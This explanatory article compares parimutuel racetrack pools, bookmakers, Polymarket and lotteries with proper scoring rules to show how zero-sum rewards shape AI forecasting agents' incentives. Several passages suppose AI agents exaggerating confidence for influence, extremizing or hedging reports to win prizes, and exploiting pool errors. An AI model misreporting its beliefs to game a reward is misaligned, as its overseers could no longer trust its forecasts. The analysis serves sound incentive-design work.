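# What parimutuel betting anomalies suggest about zero-sum rewards for AI agents

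## How betting pools and scoring rules pay

American racetracks use parimutuel betting to settle bets on horses. All the money staked on a race goes into one pool, the track keeps a cut, and those who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. The odds depend on how the bettors divided their money, not on a bookmaker, and whatever one bettor wins comes out of the others' stakes. The odds are good guides to the horses' chances, except for a well-known pattern called the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely winners lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones.

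People who build AI systems have begun to consider similar payments. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes that several language models answer the same question, each placing a wager on its probability and being paid according to how its forecast scores against the others. The wagers also serve as weights when the forecasts are combined. One reason for the proposal is that independent AI services might exaggerate their confidence to gain more influence or money.

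When an agent earns its reward by beating rivals rather than by being accurate, its incentives depend a good deal on exactly how that reward is calculated. Under some zero-sum rules, honest reporting is still the best policy, while others reward gambling, exaggeration or too much caution.

### The arithmetic of a pool

Suppose bettors stake $10,000 on which horse will win a race, and the track keeps 17%, a cut known as the track take. That leaves $8,300 for the winners. If $3,000 was bet on the winning horse, each of those dollars returns 8,300/3,000, or about $2.77, including the stake. *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2018) reports takes from 12% to 31%, depending on the track and the type of bet, with 17% for win bets at Churchill Downs and several other tracks.

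With a take of t and a share q of the money on a horse, a winning dollar returns (1 − t)/q. A bettor who gives the horse a chance p of winning expects to get back p(1 − t)/q per dollar, so the bet breaks even when p is q/(1 − t). With a 17% take, the break-even chance for the horse with 30% of the money is 0.30/0.83, or 36.1%, about six points above the crowd's figure.

Tracks have traditionally rounded payouts down, a practice called breakage, which would turn the $2.77 into $2.75. TrueNicks' *Bettors Can Soon Expect Better Returns at NYRA Tracks* gives the example of a calculated $5.48 paid out as $5.40. The New York tracks it covers switched to paying the exact cent in September 2025. A bet also lowers its own payout. Someone who adds $1,000 to the horse above raises its share of the money to 36% and cuts the return to $2.28 for everyone who backed it.

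If every horse's share of the money bet equaled its true chance of winning, every bet would return the same 83 cents on the dollar on average. In *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, Whelan (2026) uses this equality as the test of an efficient pool, but remarks that it would be a bit of a coincidence for the two to match, since money and probability are different things.

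The formula also shows that an accurate forecast is not enough to make a profit, which comes from the gap between the horse's true chance and its share of the crowd's money. If the crowd has put 30% of its money on the horse, a bettor who knows that its chance is exactly 30% loses 17 cents per dollar on average. If the true chance is 40% and the crowd's share is still 30%, a bettor who wrongly estimates the chance at 45% is off by five points but gets back $1.11 per dollar on average.

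### Paying for accuracy alone

Under absolute scoring, by contrast, the reward depends only on the agent's own report and on what happened. An obvious rule would score an agent by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so that a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. *Scores FAQ*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, shows that this rule rewards people for overstating their certainty. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, but someone who forecasts 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who forecasts 5% scores 0.80.

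A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. If S(r, b) is the score that an agent with belief b expects from reporting r, the rule is strictly proper when S(b, b) is greater than S(r, b) for every report r other than b. Whatever the agent believes, reporting that belief is then the only way to maximize its expected score.

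Under the log score, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. An agent that believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability of r expects a score of 0.7 ln(r) + 0.3 ln(1 − r). This is −0.61 at r = 0.7 and −0.76 at r = 0.9, because the small gain if the event occurs does not make up for the large loss if it doesn't. Setting the derivative, 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), to zero gives r = 0.7, and the same calculation works for any belief.

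The log score has no lower limit. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, and losses grow steeply as forecasts approach certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not. The Brier score, proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, has milder penalties. In one common form it is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. It is also strictly proper, and a misreport lowers the score, on average, by the square of its distance from the belief. Reporting 0.9 on a belief of 0.7 therefore loses an average of 0.04.

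### Three ways of paying for beating rivals

The relative schemes are easiest to compare with an example. Three agents forecast a yes-or-no event that has a 70% chance of happening. A reports 50%, B correctly reports 70% and C reports 90%.

Under difference scoring, each agent receives its own score minus its rivals' average score, so the rewards sum to zero. D. Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak introduced the idea in 2004. Some works, such as *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012), subtract the average score of all players, including the agent, which only shrinks every payment by the same factor. The Peer score on Metaculus is a difference score multiplied by 100.

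A pool-share payment divides a fixed sum among agents in proportion to the weight each put on the actual outcome. It is a parimutuel pool without the operator's take. In this example, three agents each put in $1, split between yes and no according to their forecasts, and they share the $3 in proportion to how much each put on the correct side.

A rank prize depends only on an agent's place in the final order. Winner-take-all is the extreme case, and in the table it pays $3 to the agent with the best score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that most real forecasting settings have this form, including the $1,000,000 Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings and the leaderboards of the machine-learning site Kaggle.

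| Scheme | Case | A (50%) | B (70%) | C (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring (log score) | Yes | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| | No | −0.69 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| | Average | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 |
| Difference scoring (log score) | Yes | −0.46 | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| | No | +1.06 | +0.29 | −1.35 |
| | Average | −0.01 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Pool-share payment | Yes | $0.71 | $1.00 | $1.29 |
| | No | $1.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 |
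| | Average | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Rank prize (winner-take-all) | Yes | $0 | $0 | $3.00 |
| | No | $3.00 | $0 | $0 |
| | Average | $0.90 | $0 | $2.10 |

Difference scoring puts the agents in the same order as absolute scoring. The reason is simple enough: the amount subtracted from B's score depends on what A and C said, and B cannot change it by shading its own report. (The proofs need conditions on what the agents believe about one another.)

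In the pool-share rows, every agent averages exactly $1.00, even the two that are 20 points off. The three forecasts happen to average 70%, so the pool's odds are already correct and no agent can profit from a better forecast. As in racetrack betting, accuracy earns money only when the rest of the pool is wrong. If A leaves, the pool's estimate rises to 80%, and B then averages $1.06 while C averages $0.94.

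The winner-take-all rank prize reverses the order. B has the only correct forecast but never wins the prize on a single event, because whichever way the event goes, a forecast closer to the outcome scores better. C wins 70% of the time. If the prize depended on total score over many independent events, B's advantage would begin to show.

### Risk, calibration and overconfidence

All those averages are based on the assumption that an agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the expected amount of a reward, not its spread. Luo and colleagues assume this about their language models, and it is a natural starting point for any system trained to maximize average reward. A risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward for a steadier one, while a risk-seeking agent gives up some for a more variable one.

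In the pool-share rows, all three positions average $1.00, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer one over another. A risk-averse agent prefers B's position, which pays $1.00 for certain, while a risk-seeking agent prefers A's or C's.

Payment rules can also produce risky behavior in agents with no taste for risk. Under the rank prize, an agent that cares only about its expected winnings does best with a report that scores very well on some outcomes, even if it scores very badly on the others. Someone who saw only the reports might think the agent likes risk or reasons poorly.

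A forecaster's confidence can be judged by calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen, and a forecaster whose 90% events happen only 75% of the time is overconfident. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, because someone who always quotes the long-run average for the season is calibrated but gives little information. Proper scores also reward probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, as long as that confidence is justified.

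AI agents misjudge probabilities in ways that matter for betting. In a simulated market for coding work, *MarketBench* (2026) derived each model's bids from its stated chance of solving a task. The stated chances were poorly calibrated across 93 tasks and varied much more between models than the models' success rates did, so the bids were inaccurate too. Agents can also be underconfident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four AI agents through the tournament's 104 matches. The results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted, with calibration errors of roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of this may be luck, because favorites in general won more often at that World Cup than their prices implied. The agents' bets differed far more than their picks. Returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%, mostly because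 the agents staked different amounts and gave different weight to the price.

Calibration measures what forecasters report, which may not be what they believe. If an agent reports 90% when 75% is right, it may be overconfident and sincerely believe 90%. It may also believe 75% and be extremizing, which means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than it believes, in order to win a prize. Its record is the same in both cases. Underconfidence is similarly hard to tell from hedging, in which an agent moves its report toward its rivals' reports to protect a lead. More information or better training might correct a sincere error, but a strategic one will continue as long as the payment rule rewards it.

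### An agent's report and the pool's odds

The share of a pool's money on each horse is an aggregate of individual bets, though it is also easy to mistake for somebody's belief. It can be wrong in the opposite direction from the bets that make it up.

Suppose 100 risk-neutral bettors each have $1 to bet on a two-horse race with no take. The favorite's true chance is 90%, and the bettors' beliefs about it are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, so the crowd is right on average. Bettors who think the favorite's chance is higher than its share of the pool bet their dollar on it, and those who think it is lower bet on the longshot. The favorite's share can't settle at 90%, because only half the bettors think its chance is higher than that, and their bets would make its share 50%. It can settle only at about 83%, where 83 bettors think the favorite's chance is higher than its share and 17 think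 it is lower.

Whelan uses this spread of beliefs to explain the favorite-longshot bias. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proves the general rule that, when traders are risk-neutral and take the price as given, the price settles where it equals the fraction of traders whose beliefs exceed it.

Each bet in this example, read as a forecast, amounts to a probability of 100% or 0%, but the combined odds are not extreme enough. They imply an 83% chance for the favorite and a 17% chance for the longshot, whose actual chance is 10%.

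The odds also depend on the bettors' attitude to risk, even when their beliefs stay the same. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study bettors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a cautious policy known as Kelly betting. When the price implies a 90% probability, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 95% stakes half its wealth. The price in a market of Kelly bettors is their average belief weighted by wealth, which for these 100 bettors is 90%, the correct probability.

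Honest individual forecasts can also produce a poor aggregate. Suppose an event starts out even, and three forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that points to yes and is right 70% of the time. Each correctly reports 70% given what it knows, so the average is also 70%. Someone who saw all three pieces of evidence would put the chance at about 93%. If the three exaggerated to 90%, each would misstate its own belief, but the average would be closer to 93%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Kenneth Lichtendahl and coauthors that, in a standard model of shared and private information, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts.

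Racetrack data consist mostly of odds, which combine many people's bets, while a developer who trains or pays an AI agent usually cares about what that one agent reports. Odds that overstate longshots' chances are as consistent with bettors who overrate longshots as with bettors who are right on average and each stake everything on one side.

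## What racetrack records show

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Griffith compared the odds on American racehorses with their results. He grouped horses with similar closing odds and worked out how often each group won. As Whelan recounts, the odds were a good guide to which horses were better, but horses with short odds won more often than the odds implied, and horses with long odds won less often. Bettors did not make money on any group.

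Most later studies measure average returns instead. At odds of 30/1, a winning $1 bet returns $31, including the original $1. A researcher takes every horse that started at about 30/1, imagines a $1 bet on each, and divides the total payout by the number of bets. With a 17% take and no bias, the average return would be about 83 cents at all odds. Longshots rarely win, so a reliable average for them requires a very large number of horses.

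### The size of the bias

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses official records of 6,403,712 horse starts in 865,934 US races from 1992 to 2001, about ten times as much data as any earlier study. A start is one horse in one race, but Whelan's lecture notes mistakenly describe about 5.6 million of these starts as different races. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019), a revision of *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, uses 238,297 starts at 30 US tracks from 2016 to 2018.

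| Odds | Average return per $1, 1992–2001 (Snowberg and Wolfers) | Average return per $1, 2016–2018 (Green and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | about 85 cents | 85 cents |
| 20/1 | about 75 cents | 71 cents |
| 30/1 | – | 63 cents |
| 50/1 | about 55 cents | 53 cents |
| 100/1 or longer | about 39 cents | – |

In the older data, betting at random lost 23%, more than the track's take. A random bettor puts as much money on longshots as on favorites and therefore loses more than the crowd. Snowberg and Wolfers also report that betting on the favorite in every race lost only 5.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about 15% at odds of 1/1.

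These errors in probability are small. With a 17% take, a 30/1 horse has about 2.7% of the money bet, and a return of 63 cents per dollar means that such horses win about 2.0% of the time. A 1/1 favorite has 41.5% of the money and wins about 42.5% of the time. Using the pool's 2.7% as a forecast for the longshot would worsen a forecaster's Brier score by less than 0.0001, but a bettor on that horse would lose 20 cents per dollar on top of the take. A developer who only wanted a forecast from a pool of AI agents might never notice an error of this size, but agents paid from the pool would have good reason to exploit it.

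The favorite-longshot bias has changed little since Griffith's time, and Snowberg and Wolfers found no simple betting strategy that made a profit, even on extreme favorites. Across millions of starts, they also found no statistically significant difference in the bias between the last race of the day and other races. Earlier studies with small samples had reported that bettors favor longshots even more in the last race, when most of them are losing and want their money back.

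### Love of risk or misjudged probabilities

These returns could come from bettors who know the horses' chances but enjoy risk, or from risk-neutral bettors who overrate small chances. To fit their own data, Green and colleagues needed either a risk-lover who is indifferent between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $123, or a risk-neutral bettor who treats a 1% chance as 1.9%.

Bets on which horse will win cannot show whether bettors love risk or misjudge probabilities. Suppose a horse has a chance p of winning and starts at odds of O to 1. If risk-love explains those odds, bettors must value the winning payout at 1/p, on a scale where losing the bet counts as 0 and not betting counts as 1. If misjudgment explains them, bettors must act as if the horse's chance were 1/(O + 1). Whatever the returns are, a curve of values can fit them perfectly, and so can a curve of misjudged probabilities.

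Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to more complicated bets, which have pools of their own. An exacta names the horses that will finish first and second, in that order. A quinella names the first two horses in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. These bets usually have long odds, so a risk-lover should accept poor returns on them. But someone who misjudges small chances might first judge the chance that horse A wins, and then the chance that B comes second if A wins. Neither chance has to be very small, so the errors can be modest even when the combination is unlikely.

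Win bets on horses at 4/1 and at 9/1 both lose about 18% on average, so bettors who misjudge probabilities should accept about the same return on an exacta on two such horses, whichever is picked to finish first. Risk-lovers should accept a worse return on the exacta with the 9/1 horse first, because it is the riskier bet.

The two-step method also gives exact odds. Ignoring the take, odds of 4/1 and 9/1 imply chances of winning of 20% and 10%. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse has 10 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or a 12.5% chance of coming second. The exacta then has a chance of 20% × 12.5% = 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. In the reverse order, the chance is 10% × 20/90 = 2.2%, or 44/1. Adding the two gives 4.7% for the quinella, or 20/1. In the US data, the average odds on these bets were also 39/1, 44/1 and 20/1.

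Across all the winning combinations with recorded payouts, the model of misjudged probabilities came closer to the actual prices for each type of bet:

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged probabilities | Misjudged probabilities closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of bets |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of bets |
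| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of bets |

In a stricter test, Snowberg and Wolfers used the exacta and quinella odds together to predict which of the top two horses had won. Over 60,288 races, predictions that assumed bettors misjudge probabilities rose and fell with the results, while predictions that assumed bettors love risk moved in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence against a simple love of risk, but the better-fitting model misses exacta prices by 28% on average, and neither model explains the patterns at very long odds. The result also depends on assuming that bettors judge an exacta in two steps. A bettor who judged the whole exacta at once and overestimated its small chance of winning would price it just as a risk-lover would. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge this, but cite laboratory evidence that people tend to judge such gambles one step at a time.

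### The track's own predictions

Green and colleagues attribute the misjudgments to the tracks. On the morning of a race, the track's oddsmaker publishes predicted odds called the morning line. It appears online, in the printed race card and on the track's odds board when betting opens. It doesn't affect payouts, and oddsmakers say it is meant to predict how the public will bet.

Morning lines consistently understate the chances of favorites and overstate those of longshots. They are rarely shorter than 1/1 or longer than 30/1, but horses with a morning line of 1/1 close at 1/2 on average, and those at 30/1 close at more than 50/1. A morning line of 30/1 implies about a 3% chance of winning, but only 83 of 7,869 such horses (1.1%) won. A morning line of 1/1 implies about a 40% chance, but 56% of those horses won.

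In the model that Green and colleagues propose, some bettors trust the morning line and bet accordingly. Professionals know how often horses with each morning line really win. They bet late, mostly on favorites, and tracks refund them part of the take because they bet so much. They stop when their remaining advantage no longer covers the rest of the take, so some of the bias survives. Everyone in the model is risk-neutral and nobody has trouble with small probabilities, so the bias comes from the first group's trust in inaccurate odds.

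One example is a race at Charles Town in West Virginia. The favorite, T Rex Express, had a morning line of 1/1, which implied a 41% chance of winning, while the track's past results suggested 52%. In the model, the trusting bettors put so much on two 20/1 longshots that those horses return only 28 cents per dollar bet. The professionals then bet on other horses, which lengthens the longshots' odds and raises their return to 55 cents, still below the favorite's 85 cents. In the real race, T Rex Express closed at 3/10 and won.

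The best evidence for this account is that the bias varies from track to track. At some tracks, favorites and longshots return about the same, while at others a person who bets at random loses as much as twice the take. Random bettors did worse at tracks with less accurate morning lines, with a correlation of −0.63 across the 30 tracks. People's love of risk and their grasp of small probabilities seem unlikely to differ so much between racetracks. In the 2018 version of the study, the model's predictions missed actual returns by an average of 3.1 cents per dollar, compared with 7.0 cents for a model of misjudged probabilities and 9.2 cents for a model of risk-loving bettors.

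But thirty tracks is a small sample, and something else could explain the correlation. If every oddsmaker stops at 30/1, the morning line will be least accurate at the tracks where the most horses have almost no chance of winning, even if all the oddsmakers work the same way. Green and colleagues call the practice deception and estimate that it raises betting income by as much as 25% at tracks with biased morning lines. But they could not observe the rebates, and an oddsmaker who was merely reluctant to publish extreme odds would produce much the same morning line.

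This account conflicts less with Snowberg and Wolfers than it may seem to. Their test favors wrong probabilities over love of risk as the explanation, but it cannot show whether those probabilities came from the bettors themselves or from the race card. The source matters for AI agents because several agents relying on the same flawed forecast may all make the same error, and changing their rewards would not correct the forecast.

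### Hong Kong and Japan

Parimutuel betting does not always produce the bias, and Hong Kong is the best-known exception. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, studied 2,653 races there and concluded that the bettors were either risk-neutral or risk-averse. Busche reported the same result in 1994 for another 2,690 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan.

Busche and Hall pointed to the much larger amounts bet on each race in Hong Kong. Pool size could well matter, because a skilled bettor can stake more in a large pool before worsening their own odds, and so has more to gain from finding and correcting errors.

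The morning line, a track's published prediction of the odds, may also explain the favorite-longshot bias. Tracks in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand publish ratings of the horses instead, and Green and colleagues cite studies that found no such bias in any of the three. In *Painful Regret and Elation at the Track*, Schnytzer and Luppi found that Hong Kong bettors were loss-averse, meaning that losses weighed on them more than equal gains, but showed no favorite-longshot bias. They therefore suspect that the bias elsewhere comes from some bettors knowing more than others.

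Newer data contradict Busche's result for Japan. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, analyzed 894,127 starts in Japan Racing Association races from 2004 to 2023 and found the usual favorite-longshot bias. They estimated that bets on horses that would pay 60 times the stake returned, on average, about 7 yen less per 100 yen bet than bets on horses that would pay 10 times the stake. The association holds about 3,400 races a year, so Busche's Japanese sample is equivalent to roughly half a year of racing. It may have been too small to reveal the bias, or betting in Japan may have changed since.

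Japan now has the favorite-longshot bias but no morning lines, so misleading morning lines cannot be its only cause. Hong Kong is still an exception on the available evidence, so the pool rule alone does not guarantee the bias.

### Large bets and late bets

Most studies have only the final odds, but *Parimutuel contests with strategic risk-sensitive bettors* (Geertsema and Schumacher, 2016) uses records of 126 million individual bets on New Zealand horse races from 2006 to 2014. People who bet $100 or more earned returns 7.5% better than those who bet less. In the model that best fitted the data, the large bettors were risk-neutral and had an information advantage of 0.08 in probability terms.

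Bet size is only a rough guide to skill, since some people who bet $100 are rich or reckless. Experience also seems to help. *The favorite-longshot bias, bet sizes, and the impact of experience* (2014) tracked individual New Zealanders who bet on sports at fixed odds. Experienced bettors bet more on favorites and also earned higher returns than beginners at the same odds.

The Japanese data show that the better-informed bets arrive in the last five minutes before the start. Nearly half the money in a typical race comes in during those minutes, and only about a quarter is in the pool 20 minutes before the start. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen in the last five minutes returned more to bettors. A 10% fall was associated with an extra return of about 3.4 yen per 100 yen bet. For a horse with typical odds, that is about 14 times the difference in return associated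 with a 10% difference in final odds. Odds changes in earlier five-minute periods showed no such pattern.

Hanyu and colleagues think the late money comes from people with private information, who wait so that others cannot copy them. Accounting for these late changes also reduced the measured bias by just over a quarter. Nobody could have easily profited from the pattern, because the final odds are known only after betting closes.

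Their results also raise a problem for studies that infer bettors' psychology from final odds. They simulated races in which every bettor was risk-neutral and handled probabilities correctly, and private information alone created the bias. When they applied a standard method of estimating bettors' preferences, the best-fitting model had distorted probabilities, although none of the simulated bettors distorted them. Snowberg and Wolfers's exotic bets provide a stronger test than final win odds, but they don't clearly rule out private information, because Snowberg and Wolfers mention private-information models under both of their explanations.

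### Bookmakers and Polymarket

The bias also appears in fixed-odds betting, where bettors know their payout when they bet and later bets do not change it. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, examined 56,004 professional tennis matches from 2011 to 2022. The less likely a player was to win, the more bettors lost per dollar, with especially large losses on extreme longshots. Other studies have found the same in British horse racing, European soccer, and American college football and basketball.

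Bettors' fondness for longshots should not be enough to explain poor odds on them, because a competing bookmaker could offer slightly better odds and take the business. Whelan suggests that the odds are poor because bookmakers dislike risk. In Whelan's model, the bookmaker's margin drives away more of the people who would back a strong favorite than of those who would back the longshot. The bookmaker then has many longshot bets to cover, and the profits on them vary widely, so a cautious bookmaker offers worse odds on them.

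*How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) presents a model in which a small number of insiders make little difference to the relative odds on favorites and longshots. This casts some doubt on another popular theory, that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves against insiders.

The bias also appears at bookmakers, so it does not require a pool. But Whelan points out that a bookmaker who wanted no risk would set odds according to how much money each side had attracted, as a pool does. Some of the bias at cautious bookmakers could therefore come from the same mechanism.

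Bookmakers' odds can also err the other way. *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?* (Krieger and Shank, 2026) examined bets on which team would win National Football League games. Betting $110 on the favorite in every game lost $4.53 per game on average, while always betting on the underdog lost less than a cent.

Polymarket is less like a parimutuel pool. It is an online market where traders set the prices of tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. Favorites, which they define as tokens costing at least 90 cents, earned returns of 0.3% to 0.8% before fees.

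The average return on longshots, meaning tokens that cost less than 10 cents, depends on how the average is weighted. Polymarket often lists several markets under one event, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots lost 6.3% when every market counts equally, but gained 4.1% when every event does. They lost 19.3% when every dollar counts equally, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

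The usual favorite-longshot bias was clear in markets on politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, the category most like horse racing. People who regularly bought longshots did no worse on them than other buyers, which counts against the idea that a fixed group of especially gullible traders bears the losses.

So the pool rule cannot be the only cause of the bias. It could still be an important one at racetracks, because similar returns in two markets may have different causes. Green and colleagues come to the same view after comparing racetracks, bookmakers, prediction markets and stock options.

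### What bettors believe

All these studies infer people's beliefs from their bets, but people bet for many reasons. Some choose a horse because they like its name, and others want the bragging rights of picking a winning longshot. Such bets move the odds just as a mistaken belief would. Even the curve that Snowberg and Wolfers call misperception may reflect a preference, since they note that someone could know a probability exactly and still prefer to give it more weight.

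Enjoyment must play some part in betting, because the average bettor loses the track's take. Green and colleagues have to assume that their ordinary bettors get some pleasure from gambling, since otherwise many of them would not bet. Racetrack bettors have therefore chosen to play a losing game. An AI agent that a developer enters in a competition has made no such choice, so a developer who wanted to predict its behavior from racetrack returns would have to know how much of the bias comes from people who bet for fun.

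The records also lack a comparison group. None of these studies asked the same bettors to forecast the same races for a reward that depended only on their own accuracy, so we cannot distinguish the errors the bettors would have made anyway from those they made because they were paid from a pool.

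## What lottery records show

In lotto, players pick a few numbers, the operator draws the winning ones at random, and everyone who matched them all shares the jackpot. Most lotto games are parimutuel pools, but unlike the horses in a race, all the choices have the same chance of winning. Players of the UK National Lottery in the 1990s chose six numbers out of 49, which allows 13,983,816 combinations. The only way to do better than other players, on average, was to choose numbers that few of them held, whereas racetrack bettors can also gain from knowing about the horses.

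*U.S. Lotto Markets* (Matheson and Grote, 2008) reports that 133 tickets shared the jackpot in a UK draw on January 14, 1995, about 25 times the expected number, because the winning numbers formed an interesting pattern on the ticket. Each winner got £122,510, so the jackpot was about £16.3 million. With one chance in 14 million of winning, a £1 ticket with those numbers had an expected jackpot win of 0.9 pence, compared with £1.17 for a ticket whose numbers nobody else had chosen.

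### Choosing numbers as a game

Hauser-Rethaller and König (2002), in *Parimutuel Lotteries*, reduce the problem to a coin toss. Two players each put in $1 and call heads or tails. If only one is right, that player takes the $2. If both are right they split it, and if both are wrong they lose it. Each player can expect to get back 50 cents on average if they make the same call and $1 if they make opposite calls. Both therefore want to disagree, although neither knows anything about the coin.

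If they can't coordinate, each can toss their own coin to decide, and each then expects 75 cents. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same holds in a full-sized lottery. If everyone else picks at random, every combination is equally crowded on average, and none pays better than another. Random choice is therefore a natural benchmark for real players.

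### Popular and unpopular numbers

Lottery players are far from choosing their numbers at random. When no ticket matches all the numbers, the jackpot goes into the next draw, which is called a rollover. The UK lottery sold about 70 million tickets per draw, so random choice should have produced a rollover about 1% of the time. *The economic analysis of lotteries* (Walker, 1998) found that close to 20% of 116 draws ended in one. Twice, more than 50 tickets shared the jackpot, when random choice would give about five winners, with a standard deviation of about two. Crowding explains both results, because when many people hold the same combinations, more combinations have no holder. Walker thinks luck also played a part. *The Demand for Lotto* (Farrell and colleagues, 2000) also found far more rollovers than the game's design implied.

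People often play birthdays, which favors numbers up to 31, and they like sequences and patterns. In April 1999 the German lottery drew 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 26, so anyone who had played 1 to 6 matched five numbers. Hauser-Rethaller and König report that 38,008 tickets won the prize for five matches, which paid 380 marks each, when the usual amount was 20 to 40 times higher. Walker mentions a Swiss draw in which the most popular combination had won the French lottery the week before.

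The Texas lottery also splits its smaller prizes among the winners. Matheson and Grote calculate that a ticket matching five of the six numbers won $1,656 on average over 801 drawings. The average was $922 in the 13 drawings where every number was 28 or lower, and $2,040 in the six where every number was 29 or higher. Nineteen drawings is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if players tend to pick birthdays.

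Operators seldom publish which numbers people chose, so Walker inferred each number's popularity from the winning numbers and the number of winners. A typical £1 ticket was worth about 45 pence after the operator's cut. Walker estimated that a ticket with the six most popular numbers (17, 18, 19, 23, 27 and 28) was worth 22 pence, while one with the six least popular (36, 41, 46, 47, 48 and 49) was worth £1.11, even without a rollover.

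A formula from a 1986 study of the Canadian lottery by William Ziemba and coauthors shows how choosing unpopular numbers can overcome such a large cut. *A Method for Winning at Lotteries* (Moffitt and Ziemba, 2017) explains that the expected return on a $1 ticket is $0.45 multiplied by a factor for each of its six numbers. The factor is the share of picks a number would get under random choice, divided by the share it actually gets. A ticket breaks even when the six factors multiply to 2.22, or about 1.14 each, which happens if people pick each of its numbers about 12% less often than average.

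The formula assumes that people choose their six numbers more or less independently, but the German draw makes this unlikely. *Investigating the behavioural characteristics of lottery players using a combination preference model* reports that models based on favorite numbers fit the winner counts poorly, and that a model in which players prefer clusters of similar combinations fits better. Walker's £1.11 is therefore a rough figure. The advantage is also smaller where computers pick the numbers on most tickets, as in the US, where the share is about 70%.

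Some players seem to exploit the crowd. Simon (1998), in *An Analysis of the Distribution of Combinations Chosen*, had the rare chance to study every combination played in one UK draw. Hauser-Rethaller and König say that explaining those choices requires at least three groups: people who play popular numbers, people who play random ones and people who play unpopular ones, probably on purpose. The last group was evidently too small to offset the preference for popular numbers. In Canada, the unpopular numbers became somewhat less unpopular over the years, which Moffitt and Ziemba take as a sign of modest learning.

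### Rollovers and syndicates

A rollover adds money that earlier players lost, so a ticket can be worth more than it costs even if its numbers are nothing special. If N people each choose one of t combinations at random, the jackpot J is worth J × (1 − (1 − 1/t)^N)/N to each of them. The part in the outer brackets is the chance that somebody wins, and dividing by N splits the expected payout evenly among the tickets. *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them* (Abrams and Garibaldi, 2010) applies this formula to two large US jackpots from 2007 and adds the value of the smaller prizes.

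| | Lotto Texas, April 2007 | Mega Millions, March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised jackpot | $75 million | $390 million |
| Cash value after tax | $33.8 million | $175 million |
| Possible combinations | 25.8 million | 175.7 million |
| Tickets sold | 4.2 million | 212 million |
| Jackpot's worth per $1 ticket | $1.21 | $0.58 |
| Expected return, all prizes | +30% | −26% |

The Mega Millions jackpot was five times larger but attracted fifty times as many tickets. Good bets are rare, and they mostly occur in small state lotteries that draw little attention. Matheson and Grote cite a search of nearly 23,000 US drawings that found only 290 in which a randomly chosen ticket was worth more after tax than its price.

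Even a 30% expected return doesn't make the Texas ticket a good investment, because almost every ticket loses. Abrams and Garibaldi consider someone with $1,000 to invest for a week in ordinary stocks, bonds and property funds, or in a syndicate, a group that pools its money to buy lottery tickets. By the standard method of weighing returns against variance, this investor should put less than 50 cents into the syndicate unless it buys at least about 145,000 tickets. If the whole 30% came from the jackpot, someone following the cautious policy of Kelly betting would need about $110 million before it made sense to buy a single ticket. Picking unpopular numbers has the same problem. Moffitt and Ziemba cite a 1992 study which found that a cautious bettor who relied on them would need millions of years to be fairly sure of coming out ahead.

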